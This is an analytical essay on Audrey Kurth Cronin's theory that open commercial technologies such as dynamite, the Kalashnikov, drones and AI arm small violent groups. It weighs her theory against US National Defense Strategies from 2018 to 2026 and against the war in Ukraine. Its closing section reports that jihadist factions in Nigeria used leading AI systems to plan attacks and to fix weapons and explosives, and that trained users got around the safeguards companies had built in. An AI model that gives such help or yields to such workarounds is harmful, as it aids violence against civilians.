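# Audrey Kurth Cronin on Great-Power Competition and the Technologies That Arm Small Groups

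## How widely available technology arms small groups: Cronin's theory

Audrey Kurth Cronin, an American scholar of terrorism and military technology, disputes the view that rivalry among the strongest states, above all the United States, China and Russia, is the main problem of security policy. The Pentagon adopted this view, known as great-power competition, in its National Defense Strategy of January 2018, which ranked competition between states above terrorism. Cronin accepts that the rivalry is real but argues that a strategy organised around it misses a second danger, from non-state actors. These are people or groups that use or threaten force without being a government, such as terrorist groups, insurgencies, private armies and lone attackers. Cheap technologies on open sale, including small drones and some forms of artificial intelligence, now give them means of violence that only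 armies used to have. How seriously to take this danger depends a good deal on whether her theory of how weapons spread is right.

Cronin studied at Princeton and Oxford. *Power to the People* (Stiles, 2023), a review named after her book, recounts that she advised Congress as a terrorism specialist at the Congressional Research Service after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She also held posts in the Pentagon and taught at the National War College, a graduate school for senior officers and officials. Her best-known work is *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), a study of why terrorist campaigns decline. Ten years later, in the book *Power to the People*, she asked why violent groups take up some technologies and ignore others. She now directs the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology, and her Carnegie Mellon University staff profile, *Audrey Kurth Cronin*, lists the Neave Book Prize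 for 2020 among her honours. The fullest source for critics' views of the theory is *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews with a reply by Cronin on H-Diplo, an online network of diplomatic historians.

### Closed and open innovation

Cronin classifies periods of invention by who has access to the results. *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020) describes closed innovation as a system in which the armed forces set the requirements, the state pays over many years, and contractors and scientists with rare expertise do the work. Expense keeps most outsiders away, and secrecy, security clearances and patents stop the rest. Nuclear weapons, radar, battleships and jet fighters all came from such programmes. Later improvements, such as a smaller warhead or a stealthier aircraft, are incremental and increasingly expensive. Closed technologies spread mainly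 from state to state, a process that governments track and strategists call proliferation.

In open innovation, a company develops a product, often building on earlier public research, and customers pay for it. Since the company profits from a large market, it lowers the price, hides the complexity and invites people to experiment. Someone can steer a drone with a phone, for example, without knowing how either device works. Buyers then modify the product and combine it with others, often in ways the inventor never had in mind. Cronin calls this kind of spread diffusion, and her models for it are the telegraph, the railway, the radio and the car. Nobody counts phones and the things people attach to them the way governments count warheads.

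Cronin therefore objects to the term "dual use", which implies two users, a soldier and a civilian, with parallel applications for the same technology. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, a blog post for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, she identifies four groups of users in open innovation: professionals, professional consumers or "prosumers", hobbyists and ordinary consumers. Elsewhere she proposes the term "multiuse" instead. The change has practical importance because a control that classifies buyers only as armies or firms leaves out hobbyists.

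According to Cronin, digital technologies became open because the United States government chose to open them. Around 1993, confident after the Cold War, the government shifted research money and tax incentives from defence to civilian industry and shared technologies that taxpayers had funded since the 1960s. ARPANET, a government research network, became the internet. Microchips, touchscreens and voice recognition, all products of government programmes, went into the smartphone. Google's founders developed their search engine with help from a National Science Foundation grant. Cronin argues that the policy in effect gave America's competitors and adversaries as much access to advanced technology as its allies had.

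Cronin's date of 1993 is a little too neat, since her own examples of open tinkering include owners who customised their Apple I and II computers, which went on sale in the 1970s. The 1993 decision probably increased openness that already existed. The claim still matters to her argument because it makes openness a policy that governments chose and can adjust.

Cronin looks for precedents in the second half of the nineteenth century, when the public could buy wiring kits, chemicals and explosives at a hardware shop or by post, and amateurs did serious science. Guglielmo Marconi built his radio in an attic in Bologna. The Wright brothers, who made bicycles, built an aeroplane in a workshop in Ohio. By Cronin's account, the radio, the aeroplane and high explosives each cost less than $1,000 to invent and proved crucial to later wars, though no government programme had produced any of them. Her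 account implies that the nuclear age, from which strategists took most of their concepts, was unusual.

### Lethal empowerment

Cronin uses the term "lethal empowerment" for the way accessible technologies increase the capacity of individuals and small groups to kill and to have political effect. She intends the theory to help predict which new technologies violent people will adopt. Many specialists doubt there is much to predict, since terrorists have stuck to guns and bombs for decades. Cronin grants that most attacks still use familiar tools, but she expects the range of tools to widen. She draws partly on the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who described how cheap, initially inferior products can overturn an industry whose leaders ignore them.

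Cronin's book ends with a list of the traits that make a technology attractive for political violence. Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, and the physicist Ruth Howes, in *Power to the People*, a review for the American Physical Society, each reproduce most of the list, and together they give twelve traits. Such a technology is accessible, cheap, simple to use, sold off the shelf, portable, concealable, effective and versatile. It is no longer at the cutting edge, and it belongs to a cluster of new technologies that magnify one another's effects. It also has symbolic force beyond its tactical value and lends itself to unexpected uses.

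The list does not include superiority over the weapons of states. In Cronin's account, small groups gain a share in three functions that once only a national army could perform together. These are mobilising people for violence, projecting power and integrating complex systems. Projecting power, which she also calls reach, is the ability to attack, defend or exert influence through violence. Integrating systems means, for example, making navigation, communications and a weapon work as one.

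Most of Cronin's examples come from the digital period. Boyd Brown, a reviewer in Law and colleagues, highlights her account of how the Islamic State, or ISIS, used social media to recruit more than 40,000 members worldwide. He also describes how students at the University of Virginia printed a small aircraft and used an Android phone to navigate it, in about thirty hours and for less than $2,500. Hammes adds an older example of his own, from Mogadishu in October 1993, when Somali clansmen used handheld radios and mobile phones to bring whole neighbourhoods out against an American raid, at a speed that surprised the American command. Cronin claims only that small groups perform these functions well enough to kill and to have wide political impact, not that they perform them as well as an army does.

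The historical half of this claim is too strong, at least for mobilisation. As Cronin herself recounts, the anarchists of the late nineteenth century spread their cause across continents with newspapers and pamphlets, without an army. Digital networks have made recruitment faster and cheaper, but reach and systems integration are more likely to be new. Howes doubted that Cronin had made a strong case that terrorists can launch attacks with the new technologies. The theory describes an opportunity, which groups may not use if they lack skill, money or interest.

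Deborah Avant, a political scientist who reviewed the book in the roundtable, objected that nearly all the traits on Cronin's list also make a technology useful for good ends. Low cost, ease of use and many applications help people who organise against climate change or build an app to contain a pandemic. Cronin would not deny this, since she calls innovation the engine of human progress and chose to study technologies that people had developed with good intentions. A car, a kitchen knife and a smartphone each pass most of the list's tests, yet hardly any of their owners ever attack anyone. Analysts can use the list to rule out a technology that small groups are unlikely to adopt, such as a stealth bomber, but not to estimate how many attacks will follow from a technology that passes, or how much good a restriction on it would prevent.

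On symbolic force, Jennifer Spindel, another of the reviewers in Law and colleagues, points out that a terrorist who holds up a smartphone looks like billions of other people. Dynamite and the rifle were vivid symbols partly because most people did not carry them. If she is right, today's most widely available technologies will be accessible but weak as symbols, and Cronin gives no rule for weighing one trait against another.

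### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel wanted to make a safer explosive for miners and railway builders. After experimenting with nitroglycerin, he patented dynamite in 1867. Cronin describes it as the first stable high explosive that people could detonate safely. It relied on his blasting cap, which used a small charge of one explosive to set off another.

Dynamite fits almost every entry on the list. Anyone could buy it, and in Oregon a pound cost 36 cents. The blasting cap made it simple to set off, and it was stable enough to transport. Bomb-makers could build devices small enough to carry by hand. It was also fourteen years old, and so no longer new, when the Russian revolutionaries of Narodnaya Volya ("People's Will") used it to kill Tsar Alexander II in 1881. Dynamite also had its cluster of related technologies, undersea telegraph cables and mass-market newspapers, which carried graphic reports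 of each "dynamiting" around the world. That publicity gave dynamite its symbolic force. Hammes describes a loop in which successful bombings drew new people to anarchism, and these recruits then carried out more bombings.

Government experts did not foresee the use of dynamite in small bombs. Armies wanted explosives for long-range artillery and found dynamite too unstable and too shattering, so the experts had never built such bombs. The anarchists had no bureaucracy to delay their experiments, and in this one area they were ahead of the professionals.

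Nobel tried and failed to keep control of dynamite through patents and his own factories in many countries. Rivals mixed nitroglycerin with other stabilisers and sold the result; Brown quotes Cronin's count of as many as 125 varieties. Governments hesitated to restrict a product that mines and railways depended on, even after a series of accidents and attacks. European states eventually regulated explosives, with some success. The wave of violence that Cronin dates from 1867 to 1934 reached 52 countries, according to *Power to the People*, a review by the US Air Force officer Matthew Ormsbee published by Air University Press. Hammes reports 216 bombings by anarchists and trade unionists in the United States alone.

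Her most striking evidence for diffusion is geographical. Hammes writes that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives. (Stiles gives the distance as 200 miles and mentions only attacks in Europe.) One would expect this pattern if bombers used explosives sold locally, but also if factories and bombers both gathered where there were mines, railways, large cities and angry workers. A radius of 150 miles also covers much of industrial Europe. A sharper test would be whether bombings rose in a district after a factory opened there, compared with similar districts that had none.

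In a review for Air University Press, Ormsbee questions Cronin's comparison of dynamite with today's technologies. Dynamite exists to blow things up, and he finds it hard to believe that its inventor could not have anticipated violent uses. Social media, 3D printers and civilian drones are not lethal in themselves. The difference matters because dynamite supplied the destructive energy and the bomber had only to bring it to the target, whereas someone using a phone or a small drone for coordination or delivery still has to find an explosive or a gun. Cronin's emphasis on clusters partly answers this objection, since she expects attackers to combine new devices with old weapons, but the new technologies then remove only some of the obstacles to an attack.

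### The Kalashnikov

The AK-47 assault rifle began at the opposite end of Cronin's scheme. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed it for the Soviet army, and Stalin kept it secret because he thought it gave his troops an advantage. The Soviet Union helped arm North Korea during the Korean War but did not send the new rifle. During the Hungarian uprising of 1956, newspapers around the world finally published a photograph of the rifle, held by an insurgent.

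Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, then deliberately gave the Kalashnikov away. Moscow used rifles to win and keep allies because the rouble had no value abroad. Within a few years, factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making Kalashnikovs, and Yugoslavia copied the design without permission. The rifle passed from state arsenals and factories into legal and illegal markets everywhere. It suited untrained fighters very well because it was light, durable and easy to strip and reassemble, and its parts were interchangeable. According to Hammes, it allowed small units to match government forces at close range, often in ambushes where the insurgents chose the moment.

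Reviewers disagree about how to classify the rifle. Randall Law, who introduced the roundtable, treats it like dynamite, as the product of an open revolution, whereas Brown and Stiles report that Cronin regards its development as closed. Their reading fits the history better, and it implies that a closed technology can also arm small groups. A government can release it when it sees an advantage, and the traits on the list then help it spread. Khrushchev saw an advantage partly in his contest with the West, so great-power competition helped cause the danger that Cronin accuses its advocates of neglecting.

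Cronin cites a statistic that seems to show how much difference the Kalashnikov made. Drawing on the Correlates of War Project, a data set of wars since 1816, she reports that rebels defeated state forces 34.9 percent of the time between 1900 and 1949, and 55 percent of the time after 1950. Brown notes that Cronin warns against treating the rifle as the only reason for the increase, but she calls its growing availability "an important element" that scholars commonly overlook.

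These figures cannot show that the rifle was the cause. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft used the same data in an article, *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), and then in a book with the same title, and Cronin's first percentage is identical to his. The book gives the whole series for wars in which one side was far stronger. The weaker side won 11.8 percent of them between 1800 and 1849, 20.5 percent between 1850 and 1899, 34.9 percent between 1900 and 1949, and 51.2 percent between 1950 and 1999. The share had almost tripled before there were any Kalashnikovs, and the increase after 1950 continued a trend that was then a century old.

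The numbers are also small. Arreguin-Toft counted 43 wars in each half of the twentieth century, so the rise from 34.9 to 51.2 percent amounts to seven more victories, 22 instead of 15. The numbers measure something slightly different from rebellion, because he defined the two sides as states or coalitions of states and extended the reasoning to governments that fight rebels.

Arreguín-Toft lists the spread of modern small arms as one of several rival explanations, along with the rise of nationalism and the idea that democracies fight less well than authoritarian states, and concludes that the match between the two sides' strategies predicts the outcome better than any of them. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), mainly blame the mechanisation of state armies after the First World War, because an army built around vehicles learns less from the local population.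 To isolate the rifle's effect, a researcher would have to compare rebels who had it with similar rebels of the same period who did not, and allow for the many governments whose own soldiers carried it.

In her review, Avant wondered why Cronin had not examined other small arms. Cronin replies in Law and colleagues that she never meant to take a random sample. She studied "two standout technologies", dynamite and the Kalashnikov, to learn why they had such an outsized effect when better ones did not. She argues that no other firearm compares with the Kalashnikov because it has spread five to ten times as widely as the American M-16, appears on the flag of Mozambique, and kills a quarter of a million people a year. The death figure comes from a 2006 newspaper article. Cronin adds that the book does look at failures, including ballistite, guncotton and gelignite, explosives that never caught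 on as dynamite did.

This is a fair defence of the history but a weaker defence of the prediction. A list of what two famous successes have in common will fit both, but some of the shared traits may be accidental. The explosives that failed are more useful evidence, since a trait that dynamite had and guncotton lacked is at least a possible cause of dynamite's success. A proper test of the list would score many technologies before anyone knew which ones violent groups would adopt, then compare the scores with what those groups adopted.

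## The 2018 defense strategy and what Cronin says it leaves out

American law requires the Pentagon to issue a National Defense Strategy every four years, usually as a classified document with a short public version. In the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), Jim Mattis, then the Secretary of Defense, wrote, "Inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism, is now the primary concern". He named China and Russia as the department's "principal priorities" because the threats they posed were large and might grow. By his account, China wanted to dominate its region and eventually displace the United States as the leading power, and Russia wanted a veto over its neighbours' decisions. The Pentagon would keep deterring North Korea and Iran and fighting terrorists, but would look for a cheaper approach in Iraq and Afghanistan.

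According to the Australian United States Studies Centre's *What is in Trump's new National Defense Strategy*, the strategy's principal author, Elbridge Colby, wanted planners to lower the priority of persistent but lesser threats, including terrorist groups and insurgencies. He also wanted them to assume that the United States could sustain a war with only one major power at a time.

The ranking was less of a break than it sounded. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, traces the change to Barack Obama's presidency. In 2014 his administration still saw Russia and China as potential partners as well as threats, and wanted to keep expanding its counterterrorism forces. After Russia occupied Crimea and ISIS threatened Baghdad, the administration reordered its list of threats, putting Russia first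 and terrorism last.

Mattis also described the danger that concerns Cronin. In the summary, the Department of Defense wrote that many new technologies would come from the commercial sector, so "state competitors and non-state actors will also have access to them". The United States could therefore lose some of the superiority in conventional war that it was used to. The department also mentioned terrorists, criminal organisations and hackers with growing powers of disruption, and warned that advances in bioengineering could make biological weapons easier to obtain. The summary appeared more than two years before Cronin's 2020 article on strategic surprise.

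The gap is in the Pentagon's proposed purchases. Mattis listed eight areas for modernisation: nuclear forces, space and cyberspace, command and communications, missile defence, strikes inside defended territory, dispersed bases, autonomous systems and logistics. Cyber defence would help against hackers, but nothing else on the list is aimed at people who misuse commercial products. Only the entry on command and communications mentions non-state actors, as possible culprits in cyberattacks. The classified version may have said more about them.

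Joe Biden's 2022 defense strategy still ranked major rival states above non-state groups, but narrowed the focus to China as the main long-term competitor. It called Russia an "acute threat" and kept violent non-state groups in the second tier with Iran and North Korea. The United States Studies Centre notes that the strategy also listed the spread of technology as a global danger, along with pandemics and climate change.

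Donald Trump's second administration, which calls the Pentagon the Department of War, published the current strategy on 23 January 2026. The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* puts defending the homeland first and deterring China second, followed by larger contributions from allies and a stronger arms industry. It no longer uses the language of strategic competition between great powers. Homeland defence includes action against drug traffickers, whom the administration calls "narco-terrorists", and against Islamist terrorists who are able and willing to strike the United States. It also includes "a renewed focus on countering unmanned aerial threats", meaning drones.

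On paper, then, non-state actors have become a higher priority than China, but the use of military forces only partly reflects that change. CSIS estimated that homeland missions occupied less than 1 percent of military personnel and concluded that they were not a major influence on the size and design of the forces, which the Pentagon was still adapting for a war in the Indo-Pacific. But about 38 percent of the naval strength then at sea was in the Caribbean, for a campaign against traffickers and the government of Venezuela. Drug gangs are also a different problem from the one Cronin describes, since they were rich and violent long before small drones were on sale.

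### Looking in the wrong place

In the 2020 article, Cronin argues against state-centred planning but never names the 2018 strategy. She criticises a way of thinking much older than that document, so applying her criticism to Mattis's ranking takes some inference.

Cronin argues that if most innovation is now open, the next military surprise will probably come from a commercial product, or from a use its maker never imagined. She suggests it may be "a bunch of little things used by ordinary people in new ways". Planners who watch rival states and their secret programmes would miss it, because the product is on open sale and the surprise lies in how someone uses it.

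Spending on AI supports Cronin's view of where innovation happens. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts federal spending on AI research outside defence at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. But companies' work on the most advanced AI models still fits her description of closed innovation, because it takes a great deal of money, secrecy and rare expertise. A planner can accept that the Pentagon no longer leads in AI and still reasonably think that, at the frontier, only a few organisations are worth watching.

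Cronin thinks strategists formed their habits in the twentieth century, when a state's lead in expensive weapons often decided wars. In the 1990s American officers predicted a "revolution in military affairs", in which satellites, networks and guided weapons would remove almost all guesswork from battle. The quick defeat of Iraq in 1991 seemed to prove them right. Cronin observes that they made this prediction just as their government was releasing the underlying technologies to the world market.

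She also doubts that a technological lead was worth as much as people assumed, even then. Germany entered the Second World War with more advanced radar than Britain but used it poorly, partly because of rivalry between its services. Britain built its less advanced radar into every part of its air defences. American submarine commanders had trained in peacetime to stay hidden and rely on sonar, but they used it to direct only 31 of their 4,873 known wartime attacks. These are good examples, but they don't set her view apart from the Pentagon's. Mattis wrote in 2018 that success "no longer goes to the country that develops a new technology first" but to the one that integrates it better.

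Cronin compares the "well-publicized" race between the United States and China in artificial intelligence with the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War, which she dates from 1897 to 1914. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, and Germany built ships to match. Cronin argues that each contest is only part of the technological change of its time. While governments focused on battleships, civilian industry was producing better steel, precise machine tools, oil-fuelled engines, the telegraph and stable high explosives. Together these made killing possible on a scale that no European army had prepared for, and the armies learned to cope by trial and error, with terrible loss of life.

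The parallel works well as advice about which technologies to watch. The battle fleets met in strength only once, at Jutland in 1916, and did not decide the war, while artillery and machine guns killed on a scale that few generals had expected. The parallel works less well as a warning about small groups, because the armies of great powers did nearly all of that killing. AI is also an awkward match for the battleship, because private individuals could not buy dreadnoughts, whereas Cronin herself includes simple forms of AI among the technologies now accessible to everyone.

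The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 supports Cronin's argument. By then, she writes, accessible weapons, new means of communication and violence by small groups had already spread around the world. A few conspirators were able to set off a catastrophic war between states because the great powers had armed against one another and tied themselves to allies. A planner who ranks great-power rivalry above small-group violence, or the reverse, may overlook how each makes the other more dangerous.

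Cronin applies the same reasoning to the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon effort of the 2010s to develop military robots and teams of humans and machines. An offset uses superior technology to make up for an enemy's advantages in numbers or geography. The United States had done this twice against the Soviet Union, first with nuclear weapons and then with precision-guided munitions. Cronin calls the third attempt well funded and admirable but says it uses "the wrong historical analogy". The earlier offsets depended on technologies that Washington controlled and Moscow could not easily obtain, while robotics and AI draw heavily on commercial products that rivals can also buy.

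Her criticism is sound for quadcopters but weaker for stealth aircraft, nuclear submarines and long-range missiles, which are still closed technologies in which a lead can last for decades. Even closed technologies can leak, however. Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, and the analyst Greg Grant wrote in 2019 that China had stolen enough technology to match American forces in some key areas within two decades. Cronin quotes them with approval and adds that America's choices in the 1990s made the theft easy.

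Cronin writes that paying attention to open technologies "does not mean ignoring the actions of potential state adversaries" such as China, and that nuclear deterrence remains crucial. Major powers already use small groups and private companies as proxies, she adds, and she expects professional armies and proxies to become hard to tell apart. Mattis had the same worry in 2018, when he wrote about Iran's network of proxies and operations that governments could deny. A militia that a state funds and arms fits both of the categories he ranked, and a strategy against that state is partly a strategy against the militia.

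### The case for putting rival states first

Supporters of the ranking can begin with the scale of the harm. By Cronin's own account, the wave of terrorism that began with dynamite killed or injured thousands of civilians over several decades, whereas the First World War killed millions in little more than four years. Today a war between the United States and China or Russia could involve nuclear weapons. CSIS notes that both Trump administrations and Biden's treated terrorism as a secondary threat, unlike the existential threat from a great power. A great-power war may be very unlikely in any given year, but it would be so destructive that even a small reduction in the risk is worth a great deal.

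Budgets are limited, as CSIS says, and forces stationed in one place are not available elsewhere. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, credits the 2026 strategy with admitting that the United States had overextended itself and with being more candid than earlier strategies about limited resources. According to a summary by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), however, a Stimson expert objects that the Pentagon ranks threats by importance and then implies that it can deal with the greater and lesser ones at the same time.

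The budget argument is strongest where countering both threats requires the same ships, troops or intelligence analysts. But some measures Cronin wants, such as security standards for internet-connected devices, would take little money from programs like submarines because manufacturers would pay most of the cost. A government could adopt these measures without changing the order of its military priorities.

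Mattis complained in 2018 of "strategic atrophy" after the longest continuous period of armed conflict in American history, when he believed the country's military advantage had eroded. CSIS adds that terrorists have made no major attack on American soil since September 2001. That is true only if "major" means close to the scale of the 2001 attacks, since a gunman who declared allegiance to ISIS killed 49 people in Orlando in 2016. Still, few people would now defend two decades of war in Afghanistan as a proportionate use of American power.

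Cronin agrees with much of this. In the Association of Marshall Scholars' interview *The Good Fight*, she says that international terrorism is "less threatening than in earlier decades" because allied intelligence services cooperate better. She is more worried about domestic terrorism in the United States, above all from the extreme right. She also says that governments often respond to attacks emotionally instead of strategically, which can lead to military repression or deep division at home. The 2018 ranking was partly meant to correct that kind of overreaction.

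Cronin answers that the past two decades are a poor guide. She writes in her Norwegian blog post that the attacks of 2001 happened in a different technological context from today's. Her reply is reasonable, since the absence of drone attacks before cheap drones existed doesn't show that such attacks are unlikely now. But it also means that her case rests on a forecast that the years after 2001 cannot confirm.

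Much of the disagreement disappears once one separates two claims: that governments neglect the danger from small groups with commercial technology, and that this danger deserves the same priority as rival states. A threat can be much smaller than another and still be neglected, if a little more money or attention would prevent more harm there than anywhere else.

Cronin's evidence supports the claim of neglect reasonably well, at least for 2018. The Pentagon described the problem clearly but publicly assigned almost nothing to it. The claim is harder to sustain in 2026, when drones appear under the defence strategy's first priority. The administration also has a new counterterrorism strategy, which terrorism researcher Colin Clarke discusses on the American Foreign Policy Council's *Great Power Podcast*. The existence of these documents does not show whether they have led to adequate defences.

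Cronin's evidence does not support giving small groups the same priority as major powers. She comes closest to claiming this in the 2020 article, when she writes that destabilising surprises are "as likely to emerge from small groups and individuals" or companies as directly from major powers. She offers no count of past surprises to support that statement, and equal likelihood would not mean equal harm, since one surprising move against Taiwan might do more damage than a hundred surprising attacks by small groups.

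In Law and colleagues, Avant also objected that the theory of lethal empowerment contrasts order with anarchy and so overlooks how technology helps governments do harm, including through targeted killing by drone and the manipulation of elections through social media. Cronin replied that her book does criticise authoritarian governments and describes abuses by democratic ones, but that "assessing state action is not its main purpose". Cronin may choose her subject, but nobody can rank two dangers after studying only one of them in depth, so a defence secretary cannot use her research to decide how to divide a budget between them.

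### Technology companies and Ukraine

In the 2018 strategy, corporations appear mainly as partners. Cronin sees them as powers in their own right, "much more wealthy and powerful than many states". She published the article *How Private Tech Companies Are Reshaping Great Power Competition* in 2023. Companies do not fit the division between states and violent non-state groups, because they seldom use force themselves but can decide whether others are able to.

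In the war against Russia, Ukrainian units depend on Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet service, to share information on the battlefield. Cronin (2023) notes in *Open Source Technology and Public-Private Innovation*, an essay for the online magazine War on the Rocks, that SpaceX tried to limit Starlink's use for offensive operations. Ukrainian ground forces reported only minor disruption, but a private company had tried to set terms for how a country under invasion could fight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that technology firms now manage and sometimes dominate the digital infrastructure that armed forces rely on, and that governments encouraged this by deregulating and outsourcing.

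This complicates Cronin's account of openness. Anyone may be able to buy a drone or a satellite terminal, but a company can often restrict the network or software it depends on. Cronin acknowledged this in 2020, when she wrote that technology companies were centralising power along with China and Russia. The same industry can therefore give small groups capabilities and later withdraw some of them, whereas Alfred Nobel could not disable dynamite after he sold it.

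Her essay on Ukraine is mostly about how a state benefited from open technology. She describes a system with four parts. Commercial satellites, cheap drones and citizens' phones collected information. According to the Ukrainian government, 260,000 people used a state app called Diia to report Russian activity in the first month of the invasion. Starlink and local phone networks carried the data, and software from private companies sorted it, recognising faces and tracking vehicles. Commanders saw the results on a digital map called Delta and assigned targets to artillery or drones. By November 2022, Delta was credited with destroying at least 1,500 targets.

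Molfar, a private intelligence company, compared images from journalists' Telegram channels with Google's maps and street photographs. Within two and a half hours, it had identified members of a pro-Russian brigade and located their base in eastern Donetsk. A month later, Ukraine struck the base with an American rocket launcher. The strike required an army with a powerful ally, although anyone with an internet connection could have attempted to find the base.

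Cronin called this rapid innovation a key reason for Ukraine's survival. She urged the West to help Ukraine innovate faster instead of expecting conscripts to master Western tactics in a few months. Her advice sounds much like an offset, with commercial technology making up for Russia's larger army. She herself compares it to American practice in the Cold War. The advantage may not last, since the Russians were also buying drones and copying Ukrainian tactics, though Cronin says their commanders sometimes stifled the effort.

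It is hard to say how much open technology contributed to Ukraine's success. Several of the figures come from a government at war. Ukraine also had Western tanks, missiles and intelligence, and its enemy made serious mistakes in the first weeks. Cronin does not try to separate these causes, but she does say that advanced conventional weapons will be "necessary but not sufficient" in any future war. That is a more moderate position than treating old and new technology as simple rivals.

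The war supports Cronin's warning that planners who looked only at tanks and aircraft would misjudge such a conflict. But it weakens her objection to the 2018 strategy's focus on states, because it was an invasion by one of the two powers Mattis had put at the top of his list, and a national army with foreign backing made the best use of the new devices. Someone who fully accepted the strategy's ranking of states above small groups would still have had good reason to study commercial drones.

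Cronin wrote that some of those watching Ukraine, "from individual criminals to authoritarian regimes", would in future use open technologies against innocent targets.

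## Drones and AI in the hands of small groups: the record to 2026

In March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, Cronin told a Georgetown University podcast that terrorist groups are "never at the very cutting edge" and have historically arrived in the "second and third wave" of innovation (*The Europe Desk Interview*, Georgetown Security Studies Review). She thought the digital revolution was already well into its third wave, so many of its products were established enough for violent groups to use.

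A year later, in her reply to reviewers in Law and colleagues, Cronin wrote that terrorists would probably make more use of small drones, robotics, 3D printing, facial recognition and autonomous systems. In her summary of the book, Spindel wrote that non-state groups would use autonomous and semi-autonomous systems but were unlikely to obtain or adopt "full artificial intelligence", which is Spindel's own phrase and which she does not define.

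Cronin also discussed artificial general intelligence, usually understood as a machine that can match people at most intellectual work. She guessed that it was "probably many decades" from being a serious worry, but wanted work on ethics and rules to start at once. She said people were meanwhile playing down the dangers of other technologies because they looked "cool".

### Drones

Cronin's main example was the Islamic State. She told the podcast that the group had used more than a hundred quadcopters against civilians between 2016 and 2018, while an American-led coalition was fighting it. She thought the drones were ineffective against soldiers and were meant instead to intimidate the population. A new weapon also attracts reporters, and she made the same point about the gunman who attacked Halle, Germany, in 2019. She thought the 3D-printed parts in his weapons made him less effective,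 but that he wanted the attention they would bring.

Her account of the Islamic State's aims is too narrow. The group also used drones to drop small munitions on Iraqi troops around Mosul, and General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said in 2017 that drones had nearly halted the Iraqi advance on one day. This supports her theory, because hobby drones briefly gave a non-state group some of the reach she had described.

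The idea of attacking with a remote-controlled aircraft is older than the quadcopter. In 2011 police arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, a Massachusetts man who planned to bomb the Pentagon with a remote-controlled plane. Brown mentioned the case in his review, and Cronin conceded that armed quadcopters were "not that new, after all".

Other groups have followed. ActsSocial's *Digital Shadows* describes how the Islamic State's West Africa Province (ISWAP) tried to attack a Nigerian army base with four drones carrying grenades. The group had previously used drones only to watch its enemies. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian, reports that the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone in 2023 to drop one of its members into Punjab.

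ISWAP's first armed drones appeared years after Islamic State's over Mosul, although the two groups belonged to the same network and suitable aircraft were on sale throughout. The delay fits Cronin's account of late adopters. It also suggests that skill, supply and need determine how quickly groups adopt a product once it is on the market, and her list of traits barely covers these factors.

Brown also cites the 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia's Aramco oil facilities, which he attributes to Houthi rebels from Yemen and which Washington blamed on Iran. Whoever launched it, the attack was a long-range strike on a defended industrial site, well beyond what a shop-bought quadcopter can do. Non-state groups can buy drones in shops or get them from state sponsors, much as Kalashnikovs reached such groups through Khrushchev. Only the shop route is open innovation in Cronin's sense.

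These cases show how varied the uses have become, but not how common drone attacks are or how often they fail. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bomb still accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

### Propaganda

Broekaret and Clarke, in a 2026 essay for the Hudson Institute, write that analysts have warned since at least 2018 that non-state groups might misuse AI. Propaganda was the first use that researchers documented well. The Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan has reportedly run AI courses for its propagandists since 2023, and it produced fake news bulletins after the massacre at Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024. Byman and Subrahmanian emphasize translation, which used to require people who knew the languages.

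VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) summarises a comparison of four kinds of extremist: Salafi-jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists, and networks drawn to violence for its own sake. Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky report that all four made images and videos with AI, but for different purposes. Jihadists mostly avoided gore, which could alert a platform's moderators, and human faces, which their doctrine forbids. They preferred lions, horses and masked fighters. Extreme-right users put mass murderers into cute or comic scenes, often with their victim counts written across the picture. Some of these images drew thousands of reactions on TikTok.

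The comparison is relevant to symbolic force, one of Cronin's traits. An image generator is no more a symbol than the smartphone in Spindel's objection, but it can make symbols with little effort. Each movement's culture determines which symbols work, so a moderator who looks only for blood and weapons would miss much of this material.

However, the amount of propaganda a group produces is a poor measure of its influence. CSIS points out that most propaganda fails and that people who see extremist material often reject it. Byman and Subrahmanian worry more about companion chatbots, which could answer a lonely person's doubts for months, as a human recruiter once did. They present this mainly as a risk and caution that most isolated people never become terrorists.

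### Planning

The most detailed evidence on planning comes from north-eastern Nigeria, where Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, studied the jihadist group Boko Haram, including the faction that became ISWAP. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. They included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024, according to ADF Magazine. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. The interviewees said they had begun using AI years earlier.

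ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that terrorist factions used leading AI systems at every stage of military activity, from preparing a mission to reviewing it afterwards. They described AI as "a go-to problem-solver". Members sought help with faulty weapons and explosive devices, and commanders turned to AI when trenches around army bases stopped their attacks. Trained users could get around the safeguards companies had built in.

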